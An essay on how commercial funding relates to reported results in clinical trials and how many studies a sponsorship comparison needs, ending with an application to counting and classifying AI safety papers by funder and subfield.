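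The gap is much larger when researchers compare trials of different treatments. In the 509 trials that Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado studied, new treatments multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 1.92 with for-profit funding and by 1.32 with nonprofit funding. The ROR is therefore 1.32 ÷ 1.92, or 0.69, with an interval from about 0.61 to 0.77. The two sets of trials differ in other ways, so the contrast with 0.95 is only suggestive, but we would expect it if much of the crude gap came from differences in what companies test and how they test it. Among the 509 trials, 80% of the for-profit ones tested drugs, compared with 38% of the nonprofit ones.

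The average of 0.95 combines two kinds of study. Those that compared trials by whether a company had funded them gave an ROR of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those that compared trials by the risk that a commercial funder had influenced the work gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that trials with a high risk of influence showed benefits about 12% larger on the odds ratio scale.

Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (P = 0.02). The difference would make sense if company funding matters mainly when the company also has control over the trial. However, the two groups consist of different studies, which may have covered different treatments, and there were only eight studies in total. The researchers wrote that their findings needed confirmation, but they still advised caution about commercially funded trials, especially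 those in which the funder may have been directly involved in the design, conduct, analysis or reporting.

The same research group has assembled a larger database called COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials). In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues describe how they persuaded the teams behind 17 meta-epidemiological studies to share their data. Seven of the teams had never published an analysis by funder, so including their data guards against bias from selective publication of such comparisons.

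In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues started with 728 meta-analyses and 6,841 trials. They removed overlapping meta-analyses and those in which every trial had the same type of funding, which left 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. Their preliminary ROR was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which suggests that company-funded trials show somewhat larger benefits.

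That figure comes from only the largest of the 17 studies, which supplied about a fifth of the meta-analyses. The group does not appear to have published its main analysis yet, and the other studies could move the estimate in either direction. The database also lists no funding source for 35% of the trials.

Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues (2023), in *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, analyzed 164 heart drug trials from five leading medical journals and found no gap between industry-funded and other trials. They reported an ROR of 1.01 (0.93 to 1.09), but they divided in the opposite direction, so a value above 1 means larger benefits with industry funding. Inverting it gives 0.99 (0.92 to 1.08).

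Bührer and colleagues counted a trial as industry-funded only if a company had taken part in its design, conduct or analysis. Trials that only received free drugs counted as independent. This definition is close to the "funder influence" that was associated with larger benefits in the 2023 review, but Bührer and colleagues found no such difference, possibly because their outcomes were mostly deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which leave less room for judgment than ratings of pain or mood.

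The comparison is also weaker than its narrow interval suggests. Only 20 trials (12%) lacked industry funding, although a breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies 32. These trials were spread across several groups of drugs, and each group combined different drugs, so company-funded and independent trials were only loosely matched.

### The same drug with and without its maker's money

Oostrom, an economist, matched trials more closely by comparing tests of the same pair of drugs. In 1993 the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 double-blind trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

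Oostrom extended this comparison to 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. The main analysis covered 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients given a particular treatment). An arm counted as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of its authors, released the data on its website, or appeared in the acknowledgments or disclosures. When Wyeth funded a trial of Effexor against Prozac, for example, only the Effexor arm counted as sponsored.

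The antidepressant paroxetine shows how the comparison works:

| Trials of paroxetine against placebo | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by its maker or marketer | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

"Improved" means that a patient's depression score fell by at least half. The sponsorship effect is 16 − 2, or 14 percentage points. As an ROR, this would be about 0.57, far from the averages in the meta-epidemiological studies. Paroxetine is a striking example, but the direction is typical, since the difference favored the sponsored drug in 31 of the 42 drug combinations with varying sponsorship.

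To combine all the drugs, Oostrom used a regression of this form:

efficacy = a + b × sponsored + constant for this drug in this drug pair + controls

Because each drug in each pair has its own constant, b reflects only differences between trials of the same two drugs. Efficacy is how far a drug outperformed the placebo, or the least effective arm if there was no placebo, and it averaged 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations, an increase of 49%. It also raised the chance that a drug would be the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39%.

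Sponsored trials tended to take place earlier in a drug's life, and a drug may win approval partly because of lucky results that later trials fail to repeat. This could explain some of the effect, but when Oostrom used only trials published after approval, the effect fell by just 15%. The result is less secure for antipsychotics, which supplied about a quarter of the data and showed no statistically significant effect when analyzed alone.

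#### The part played by unpublished trials

Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients. Oostrom estimated that all the recorded features of the trials and patients together explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the interval ran from −38% to 45%. Unrecorded features, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients, could also have mattered.

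Unpublished trials seem to matter much more. The data included 77 of them, and sponsored arms with weak results were especially likely to go unpublished. Adding these trials to the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.

There are probably many more unpublished trials that nobody outside the companies or universities has seen. To estimate how many, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010. Only 23%, or roughly one in four, had results in the data. If each of the 77 unpublished trials in the data stood for four similar ones, the sponsorship effect would fall by about 50%. If every trial in the data, published or not, stood for four, and all the missing trials resembled the 77, it would fall by about 90%.

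The last figure requires counting each known unpublished trial 19 times, which is a strong assumption. Some missing trials may have stopped early or gone unreported for reasons unrelated to their results. Oostrom's conclusion that unpublished trials explain most of the effect is plausible, but the estimates are consistent with anything from a modest share to nearly all of it.

The timing provides some further support. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a failure. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that year. But publication habits and reporting laws were also changing, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

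#### Why this gap is larger

Oostrom's results may differ from the pooled RORs because mood ratings depend more on judgment than death counts do, and because many of the psychiatric trials predate trial registration. An executive at a research contractor told Drug Discovery News, for *Sponsorship effect*, that Oostrom's findings might not apply to other kinds of drugs.

How a study codes sponsorship may matter even more. A study that records only whether a company paid for a trial would group Wyeth's and Eli Lilly's trials of Effexor together, although the two companies wanted opposite results. Oostrom instead recorded which drug each funder sold. The sponsorship effect was 39% of average efficacy in drug pairs that included trials without company sponsorship, but 83% when the comparison included only company-sponsored trials. If rival companies push results in opposite directions, a simple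 split between commercial and noncommercial funding could average out much of the effect.

### How conclusions can differ when effects barely do

Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.34 for favorable conclusions is consistent with an ROR of 0.95 for treatment effects. The risk ratio is based on how often studies pass a threshold, and a small change in effect size can push many studies over it.

Suppose a drug's true odds ratio is 0.67 and each trial's log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.18. About 60% of such trials will find a statistically significant benefit. Now suppose company-funded trials of the same size exaggerate the benefit slightly:

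| ROR | Other trials with a significant benefit | Company-funded trials with a significant benefit | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 71% | 1.17 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |

If authors recommended the drug whenever the benefit was significant, an ROR of 0.90 would produce almost exactly Cochrane's ratio. A small exaggeration would matter less in fields where nearly all trials succeed or nearly all fail by a wide margin, since fewer trials would be close to the threshold.

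The ratio for conclusions can be above 1 even if the ROR is exactly 1. In the same example, company-funded trials with about 1.6 times as many patients would reach the 80% rate without any exaggeration. But it isn't clear that companies run larger trials. In the study by Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, for-profit trials had a median of 800 patients and nonprofit trials had 647, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the survey that Lima and colleagues discuss, the industry-funded trials were smaller.

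More promising products and generous wording would also raise the share of favorable conclusions without affecting the ROR. The two figures are therefore compatible, but the ROR limits the possible explanations for the gap in conclusions. If company-funded trials really do report nearly the same effects as other trials of the same treatment, distorted data can explain only a small part of the gap where few trials are close to the threshold. The choice of products and comparators, and the way authors interpret their results, would have to explain most of it.

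### Whether funding belongs in a risk-of-bias tool

Cochrane reviewers rate each trial with a risk-of-bias tool, a list of ways the trial's methods could have produced a wrong answer. In 2013 Lisa Bero, a co-author of the pooled reviews, argued that the list should include funding, and Sterne argued against including it.

Bero's best argument was that the standard checks for bias miss something, because company-funded trials score as well on them as other trials do, yet favor the sponsor more often. Bero thought opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every mechanism of bias and measure it perfectly. Until they can, funding serves as a warning about mechanisms that nobody has recorded. The warning would be useful even when a company had paid for every trial of a drug, leaving reviewers no independent trials for comparison.

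Sterne replied that the fault often lies outside the individual trial. One example was the flu drug Tamiflu, for which negative studies almost certainly went unpublished. Each published result could be accurate while a meta-analysis of them was badly wrong. Marking down the published trials would misplace the blame and would not reveal what the missing trials had found.

Both wanted reviewers to take funding seriously, but they disagreed over whether funding alone should count against a trial. Sterne proposed that every Cochrane review display conflicts of interest, and that reviewers search especially hard for unpublished results when most of the evidence came from a company with a stake in the outcome. Sterne also proposed that reviewers examine the choice of comparator and, where possible, compare all available treatments at once.

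Oostrom's results mostly favor Sterne, since unpublished trials explained more of the sponsorship effect than any recorded feature of the published ones. The pooled ROR of 1.06 for funding itself is also little reason to rate a trial lower simply because a company paid for it. But Sterne's remedy depends on finding the missing trials, and most of the registered antidepressant trials had no results in Oostrom's data. Bero's warning is still useful when reviewers cannot find those trials.

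Cochrane has not adopted Bero's proposal. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five areas of possible bias in the later version of Cochrane's tool, and funding is not among them. Lima and colleagues sided with Sterne again in 2024. Two of the COMFIT researchers, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Andreas Lundh, have joined an effort to develop a separate tool, TACIT, for dealing with conflicts of interest in trials.

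Reviewers could compromise by rating how much control the funder had, since the ROR of 0.88 came from studies of funder influence, but they would often lack the information to do this. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to state who controls a trial's design, analysis and publication. But in two samples of protocols from 2016, only 61% and 39% described the role of the sponsor and funder.

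## How many studies the design needs

The number of studies needed for a sponsorship comparison depends on how much the odds of a favorable conclusion differ between funders, how often independent studies reach favorable conclusions, how evenly the studies are divided between funders, and how many coding errors the team makes.

A few dozen studies can be enough to detect a very large gap. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, cites the gap in unfavorable findings in Lesser and colleagues' drinks research, which came from only 35 experiments, 16 of them funded solely by industry. If funding made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Detecting a gap of two or three percentage points could take thousands of studies.

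### The basic calculation

A team first chooses the smallest gap it wants to be able to detect. It then chooses the power, which is the probability of finding a statistically significant gap if the true gap is that size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing it. With equal groups, the number of studies needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

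where p₁ and p₂ are the favorable shares of sponsored and other studies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Together they give a multiplier of about 7.85.

For the running example's 80% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or 79 studies per group after rounding up. Halving the gap more than quadruples the number:

| Other studies favorable | Sponsored studies favorable | Risk ratio | Studies needed per group |
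|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 51% | 3.2 | 25 |
| 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 79 |
| 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 354 |
| 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 282 |
| 95% | 97% | 1.02 | 1,504 |

The first row uses the percentages from Als-Nielsen and colleagues' drug trials. The second row is close to what Cochrane's pooled ratio of 1.34 implies if 60% of a field's independent studies are favorable.

When 95% of independent studies are favorable, sponsored studies can't be favorable much more often. Even if every sponsored study were favorable, the team would need about 150 studies per group. With the running example's odds ratio of 2.67, 98% of sponsored studies would be favorable, and the team would need about 560 per group. The formula is only rough this close to 100%. In such a field, a stricter definition of "favorable", such as a recommendation without reservations, could lower the base rate and reduce the number of studies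 needed by hundreds.

Measuring a gap precisely takes more studies than detecting it. Narrowing the running example's interval from 1.11–1.61 to 1.21–1.47 would take about 390 studies per group instead of 100. Among industry-sponsored statin trials, Bero and colleagues found an adjusted odds ratio of 34.55 for conclusions favoring the funder's drug, with an interval from 7.09 to 168.4. That interval is far enough above 1 to show a clear association, but too wide to give a useful estimate of its size.

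Small comparisons also tend to exaggerate the gaps they detect. With 25 studies per group and a true gap of 20 points, a team has about a 35% chance of a significant result. The observed gap must reach about 25 points to be significant, so every significant finding in the expected direction would overstate the true gap. A team that bases its sample size on a large gap from a small earlier paper will therefore probably collect too few studies.

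### When one funder dominates

In most fields one kind of funder pays for more studies than the other. With n₁ sponsored studies and n₂ others, 80% power requires

p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ = (p₁ − p₂)² ÷ 7.85

For a gap of 80% against 60%, this gives:

| Sponsored to other studies | Sponsored | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 79 | 79 | 158 |
| 1 to 3 | 48 | 144 | 192 |
| 1 to 9 | 37 | 333 | 370 |
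| 3 to 1 | 174 | 58 | 232 |
| 9 to 1 | 459 | 51 | 510 |

Each study added to the larger group helps less than the one before. Even with unlimited independent studies, the team would need 32 sponsored ones, because with fewer, chance variation among the sponsored studies alone would exceed the permitted error.

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials, almost exactly the total needed if the two groups were the same size. But 120 trials declared industry funding and only 37 did not. This imbalance lowers the power from 80% to about 62% for detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 60%. Power falls somewhat further because the main analysis left out some trials. The paper still reported a significant difference, with positive main outcomes in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others (P = 0.015).

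The difference was no longer significant among trials with an active comparator (85% against 71%) or among those with a placebo or no comparator (89% against 80%). Detecting the first gap would take about 134 trials per group, and detecting the second would take about 250, so these results cannot show whether the choice of comparator explains the overall gap.

Several of the null findings in earlier sections came from comparisons with even less power. The hand surgery study, with 32 industry-funded trials and 146 others, had about a 69% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 60%. The chance was about 24% for the infant-formula trials with a known funder and 21% for Jørgensen and colleagues' comparison of 10 industry-supported meta-analyses with 18 others.

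A field may lack one of the groups. Rulon, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses*, set out to test whether industry sponsorship was associated with favorable findings in systematic reviews of melanoma treatments. They screened 2,388 records and kept 23 reviews. Public bodies or universities had funded nine, eight had no funding, and six had no funding statement. None reported company funding, so Rulon and colleagues could not calculate a ratio. Even if companies had paid for all six reviews with no statement, six is far short of 32.

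The team could still compare reviews by their authors' ties, which it checked against payment databases, patents and earlier disclosures. Conclusions favored the treatment in 9 of 12 reviews with a conflicted author (75%) and 5 of 11 without one (45%). The risk ratio is 1.65, but its interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.4. Rulon and colleagues concluded that author conflicts did not appear to influence the outcomes. That is too strong, because with 12 reviews in one group and 11 in the other, the chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 60% is only about 19%.

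The melanoma data also contain a larger gap between two groups without company funding. Conclusions favored the treatment in 8 of the 9 reviews with public or university funding, but in only 3 of the 8 unfunded ones. (For the first group, the paper's text gives 3 of 9 and its table gives 8 of 9, but only the table's figure matches the overall totals.) A gap of that size between company-funded and other reviews would have looked like evidence of industry influence.

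### The cost of coding errors

Coding errors and undisclosed ties shrink the observed gap, as explained in the section on coding. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the required number of studies is multiplied by roughly 1 ÷ (observed gap ÷ true gap)². If coders classify 90% of conclusions correctly, the observed gap is 80% of the true one, and the team needs about 1.6 times as many studies (1 ÷ 0.8²). If ties are as poorly disclosed as in social media research, the observed gap is 64% of the true one, and the multiplier is about 2.4.

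The exact numbers differ slightly because the errors also change the percentages. In the running example, the design needs 79 studies per group with neither problem, 134 with only the coding errors, 183 with only the hidden ties, and about 320 with both.

Hidden ties also make the groups look less balanced than they are. A team that knew every tie in the social media literature would have nearly equal groups and need about 160 papers. If the team relied on the papers alone, it would place only 20% of them in the industry group. With the coding errors as well, it would need about 190 papers in that group and 750 in the other, almost six times as many in total. At some point, searching CVs and grant announcements for the missing ties takes less work than finding and coding hundreds more papers.

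A larger sample does not help when coders judge company-funded papers differently from the rest. It narrows the confidence interval around the wrong ratio.

### Studies that resemble one another

The formulas above assume that each study's conclusion is independent of the others. But if one team publishes five papers on the same drug, the fifth conclusion is often easy to predict from the first four.

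Statisticians face the same problem in trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. They use the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how alike the members of a group are. HealthKnowledge's *Clustered data* explains that an ICC of 0 means members of a group are no more alike than people from different groups, so each person counts as a full observation. An ICC of 1 means that members of a group are identical, so the sample is effectively only as large as the number of groups.

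Between these extremes, the usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

where M is the average number of members in a group. Dividing the sample by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, work through a trial with 625 children in 21 classrooms, an average of 29.8 per class. With an ICC of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 28.8 × 0.02, or 1.576. The 625 children provide about as much information as 397 independent ones.

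Suppose a team finds 80 sponsored studies and the ICC is 0.1. If 16 research groups wrote five studies each, the design effect is 1.4 and the 80 studies count as 57. If four companies produced 20 each, the design effect is 2.9 and they count as only 28. That is below the minimum of 32, so the sponsorship comparison could not reach 80% power however many independent studies it included.

More studies from these four companies would help only slightly. If each company published 40, the 160 studies would count as 33, and the effective number could never exceed 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40, however many they published. To learn much more about sponsored research in general, the team would need studies from other companies.

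The right ICC for research conclusions is uncertain, so a planner should try several values. Higgins and colleagues report that values below 0.05 are typical in health trials, but that smaller natural groups, such as families, tend to have higher values than towns or regions. A research team working on one product seems closer to a family, so an ICC of 0.1 or more is plausible.

The correction applies when all of a team's studies fall into the same funding group. If a team has published studies both with and without company money, comparing the two sets removes the effect of the team's usual methods and opinions. Such teams can be more informative than one would expect from the number of papers they have published.

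### How many papers a pool needs

A review that pools sponsorship comparisons needs enough papers as well as enough primary studies. The funding gap may really differ between fields, and studying one field more thoroughly reveals nothing about the others. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, give the variance of the pooled estimate for k papers of equal size:

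variance = (σ² + τ²) ÷ k

Here σ² is the chance variance within each paper, and τ² (tau squared) is the variance between the true log ratios of different fields. Larger papers reduce σ² toward zero, but the variance of the pooled estimate cannot fall below τ² ÷ k.

The rough figures derived earlier from Cochrane's 2012 review were 0.10 for the spread from chance (σ) and 0.19 for the spread from real differences (τ). With those values, detecting an average risk ratio of 1.31 with 80% power takes five papers. If each paper covered ten times as many studies, the review would still need four. Detecting an average ratio of 1.15 would take 19 papers, or 15 if each covered an unlimited number of studies.

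Spreading the same number of studies over more fields improves the chance of detecting an average effect. Suppose a team can code 400 studies, half of them sponsored. If it covers two fields with 200 studies each, its chance of detecting an average ratio of 1.31 is about 44%. With ten fields of 40 studies each, the chance is about 85%, even though each comparison is too small to be reliable alone. But if the team only wants to know about one field, it should put all 400 studies there.

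These calculations treat τ² as known, but reviewers must estimate it, and they cannot do that well from a few papers. Jackson and Turner calculated the power of 1,991 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews and found that pooling usually required at least five studies to consistently give more power than the individual studies had. When there are few studies and their results differ widely, the standard method also produces too many false positives.

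Cochrane's estimate for favorable results on harms, a ratio of 1.37, pooled only four papers, too few to detect a ratio of that size reliably. If new papers varied as much as those four, a review would need about 48.

### Numbers for comparing trials of the same treatment

Meta-epidemiological studies need many trials because they look for small differences in treatment effects. For years there was little guidance on sample size. *Comparison of Treatment Effect Estimates for Pharmacological Randomized Controlled Trials*, which compared trials in older people with trials in adults generally, reported that there was no validated way to calculate power, and it arbitrarily chose a target of 50 meta-analyses.

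Giraudeau, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size Calculation for Meta-Epidemiological Studies*, derived a formula for the number of meta-analyses needed. It allows the influence of a trial feature, such as company funding, to vary among trials within a meta-analysis and between meta-analyses. Power depended mostly on the number of trials per meta-analysis and the share of trials with the feature. In simulations, the formula overestimated power because it gives every trial equal weight. Giraudeau and colleagues recommend using the formula as a rule of thumb and simulation for a more accurate answer.

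According to Nejstgaard and colleagues, the meta-analyses in COMFIT, the database of trials by funder, contain a median of seven trials, and 28% of all trials have noncommercial funding. A typical meta-analysis would therefore have about two noncommercial trials, too few for it to show much on its own. The database can detect small differences only because it combines 554 meta-analyses.

Hempel, Miles and colleagues (*Risk of bias*, 2013) simulated how many trials a team needs to detect any yes-or-no feature that changes measured treatment effects. They based one set of simulations on 200 real trials whose results varied widely (I² of 92%). The table gives the power to detect a feature that changes the effect by 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Oostrom's sponsorship effect for psychiatric drugs, 0.17, falls between the two.

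| Difference in effect | Number of trials | Power if 50% have the feature | Power if 20% do | Power if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 75% | 57% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 95% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 800 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 75% | 53% | 39% |

Even 800 evenly divided trials fell short of 80% power for the smaller difference. Adding trials increased power much more than enlarging them. In a less varied set of simulations, 50 trials with 50 patients each had about 45% power to detect a difference of 0.2. Giving each trial ten times as many patients raised this to only 55%, while doubling the number of trials raised it to 75%.

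Hempel and colleagues conclude that a nonsignificant result should not count as evidence that a feature makes no difference. They also suggest adjusting for other features that explain why results vary, which is easier than finding more trials. Each added feature uses up about as much information as one trial provides. This works only if the added features aren't closely correlated with the one under study, but company funding is often associated with particular drugs, comparators and designs.

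A good plan also cannot guarantee that enough studies exist. *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* used the approach of Giraudeau and colleagues to plan its sample. It found only 81 suitable meta-analyses, at the low end of the expected range, and reported limited power as a result.

### The rule of ten

Reviewers can use meta-regression to examine why the funding gap is larger in some fields than in others, by relating the ratio in each paper to features such as whether it covers drugs or devices. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression when there are fewer than ten studies, and cite typical advice to have at least ten for each feature. By that standard, Cochrane's 29 papers on conclusions could support an analysis of two features.

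The rule has little support. In *rule of thumb miminum number of studies per factor level meta-regression*, a 2022 discussion on a mailing list for meta-analysts, one contributor noted that the handbook gives no reference for the rule and knew of no empirical evidence for it. They suspected that it came from similar advice about ordinary regression.

With ten papers, the team could reliably detect only large differences. Suppose five cover drugs and five cover devices, and their risk ratios vary as much as those in Cochrane's 2012 review. The team would have 80% power only if the average risk ratio in one group were about 1.5 times that in the other, for example 1.9 against 1.3. If only two of the ten papers covered devices, one average would have to be about 1.6 times the other. Deeks and colleagues also warn that ten studies per feature are too few when the feature is unevenly distributed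 across studies.

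## The number and funding of AI safety papers

There are now enough AI safety papers to compare results by sponsor across the whole field. But few papers cover the topics where an AI company has the most obvious stake in the answer, and it is often hard to find out who funded a paper.

### Counting the papers

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes, one of which was AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. There were 9 in 2019, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The count for 2026 was already 999, although NeurIPS had not yet taken place.

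The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields. The largest was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended, was second with 457. Only 55 papers were about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another 34 were about scheming and deception, in which a model misleads people about its aims or actions.

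Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three, and counted 2,182 safety papers. Only 11 of these were about dangerous-capability evaluations and 14 about scheming and deception. Much of the difference may be because Silva's count stops at 2025 and puts 91 papers in a separate category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness.

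Which papers belong in the field is also uncertain. Silva had a second language model repeat the classification on a sample of papers. The two models agreed well on which papers deserved a closer look (kappa 0.89), but less well on whether safety or ethics was a central concern of those papers (0.46), which decided whether they were counted. The low kappa partly reflects how many papers passed (77%), and when the models disagreed, a human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. The overall total is therefore probably about right, but a few borderline decisions matter much more in a subfield with 11 papers, or even 55.

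### Research outside the conferences

The conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, including preprints from the websites of 35 research labs and individual researchers. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude models started from about 350 known papers and looked for later ones that cited at least three of them. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers, though its creator thought most were not substantive.

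Company research may be especially likely to appear outside the conferences. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on company websites and a preprint server. Nine of these (11%) were safety evaluations, which the paper defines as tests for dangerous capabilities, compared with only 2.4% in the conference classification. The companies have surely published more evaluations since, but nine is far below the minimum of 32 sponsored studies in the running example.

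Delaney and colleagues also note that companies keep some safety research to themselves because publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments, or sometimes because nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. None of these reasons involves hiding bad news. But if unfavorable findings go unpublished more often than favorable ones, the published papers will overrepresent favorable findings, as the published drug trials do.

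Adding system cards, the reports that companies write and publish about their own new models, would enlarge the sponsored group without adding any independent papers for comparison. They are still an obvious place to look for favorable conclusions, because they contain many of a company's own safety tests.

### Who is behind the papers

The 2026 classification included a search for funders in the full text of about 2,300 safety papers. A script searched the first page and the acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

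About 600 papers, roughly a quarter, had a verified connection to a listed organization or funder. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These numbers depend heavily on how much involvement is required. Google DeepMind appeared to have led only 42 of its papers, so counting only papers that a company led would remove more than half of Google DeepMind's papers from the sponsored group.

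Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy was credited in the most papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (10). A team comparing company-funded papers with the rest would need to decide how to classify charity-funded papers. Open Philanthropy does not sell AI models, but it has supported work on AI risk for years and may have its own views about which findings matter.

Some of the other 1,700 papers may also have industry ties. The program searched only for names on its list, so a paper funded by an unlisted company would look the same as one with no funding. It could also miss a credit deep in an appendix. The problem is growing, because the share of safety papers with a listed organization or funder behind them fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

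Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers by institution instead. They searched for generative AI research published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, they identified 383 corporate and 795 academic papers on safety and reliability.

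That is about twice as many papers as the conference classification found through 2024, even though Strauss and colleagues covered only 11 institutions. Their definition is broader and includes problems such as bias and the reliability of products already in use. They also counted preprints and company blog posts, but not system cards.

The split between 383 and 795 is based on where the authors worked, so a university paper with a company grant would still count as academic. Strauss and colleagues usually divided credit for a paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI, for instance, counted as half an OpenAI paper. This is sensible for measuring output, but a sponsorship comparison cannot divide a paper's single conclusion this way.

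### How large a gap these papers could reveal

If all 1,178 papers in the Strauss dataset were suitable and 60% of the academic papers reached favorable conclusions, a meta-analysis would have 80% power to detect a corporate rate as low as about 68%.

That assumes papers from the same company are no more alike than papers from different companies. With an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the 383 papers from five companies would count as only about 45 independent ones, and the team could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more.

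The numbers are much less encouraging for a single topic. Suppose that a quarter of the 55 dangerous-capability papers have a link to a funder with a stake in the result, which gives 14 sponsored papers and 41 others. If the true favorable rates are 80% and 60%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/14 + 0.6 × 0.4/41) = 0.131, or about 13 points.

The observed gap would have to reach 26 points to be significant, so if the true gap were 20 points, the team would find a significant difference about one time in three.

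The same calculation for other subfields, again with a quarter of the papers sponsored, gives:

| Subfield | Papers | Sponsored and other | Chance of detecting 80% against 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 164 and 493 | Over 99% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 286 | 72 and 214 | 93% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge) | 164 | 41 and 123 | 74% |
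| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 14 and 41 | 33% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 9 and 25 | 23% |

Interpretability has plenty of papers, but many propose a method or explain how part of a model works, so it may be unclear which conclusion a company would prefer.

The one-in-three figure is also optimistic. It would fall to about one in five if coders classified only 90% of conclusions correctly. Assuming that a quarter of the papers are sponsored may also be too high, because the 600 papers with a verified connection include those linked only to charities, universities or training programs. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together had authors on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total, which would be five or six of the 55. However, their share may well be larger for work on dangerous capabilities than for safety research in general.

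The design needs 192 papers if one in four is sponsored. If dangerous-capability evaluations keep their present share of conference safety papers, there will be 192 of them once the total number of conference safety papers reaches about 8,100, three and a half times today's number. At recent publication rates that might take only a few years, and including preprints would shorten the wait.

### What counts as funding

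In a drug trial, the sponsor is often a company that pays a hospital or university to do the work. AI companies do much of their safety research themselves, so the most important tie to a sponsor is often employment. A paper written entirely by Anthropic staff may have no funding statement because there was no outside grant. Someone classifying papers by sponsor would record it as unfunded if they looked only for grants.

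At least six kinds of tie could matter:

| Tie | Example | Where a coder might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | An author works for an AI company | Affiliations |
| Grant | A company or charity pays for a university project | Acknowledgments |
| Fellowship | A program supports a new researcher and provides a mentor from a company | Acknowledgments, sometimes affiliations |
| Equity | A former employee still owns shares in the company | Competing-interests statement, if there is one |
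| Computing credits | A company gives the authors free use of its cloud service or models | Acknowledgments |
| Model access | A company lets outside researchers test an unreleased model | Methods section or acknowledgments |

One AI safety paper can have ties to several organizations. MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers, gives each fellow 12k for computing, according to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Some fellows work with mentors from AI companies. To identify the interests behind such a paper, a researcher coding it for a meta-analysis might need to know who funds the program, who employs the mentor and who supplied the computing.

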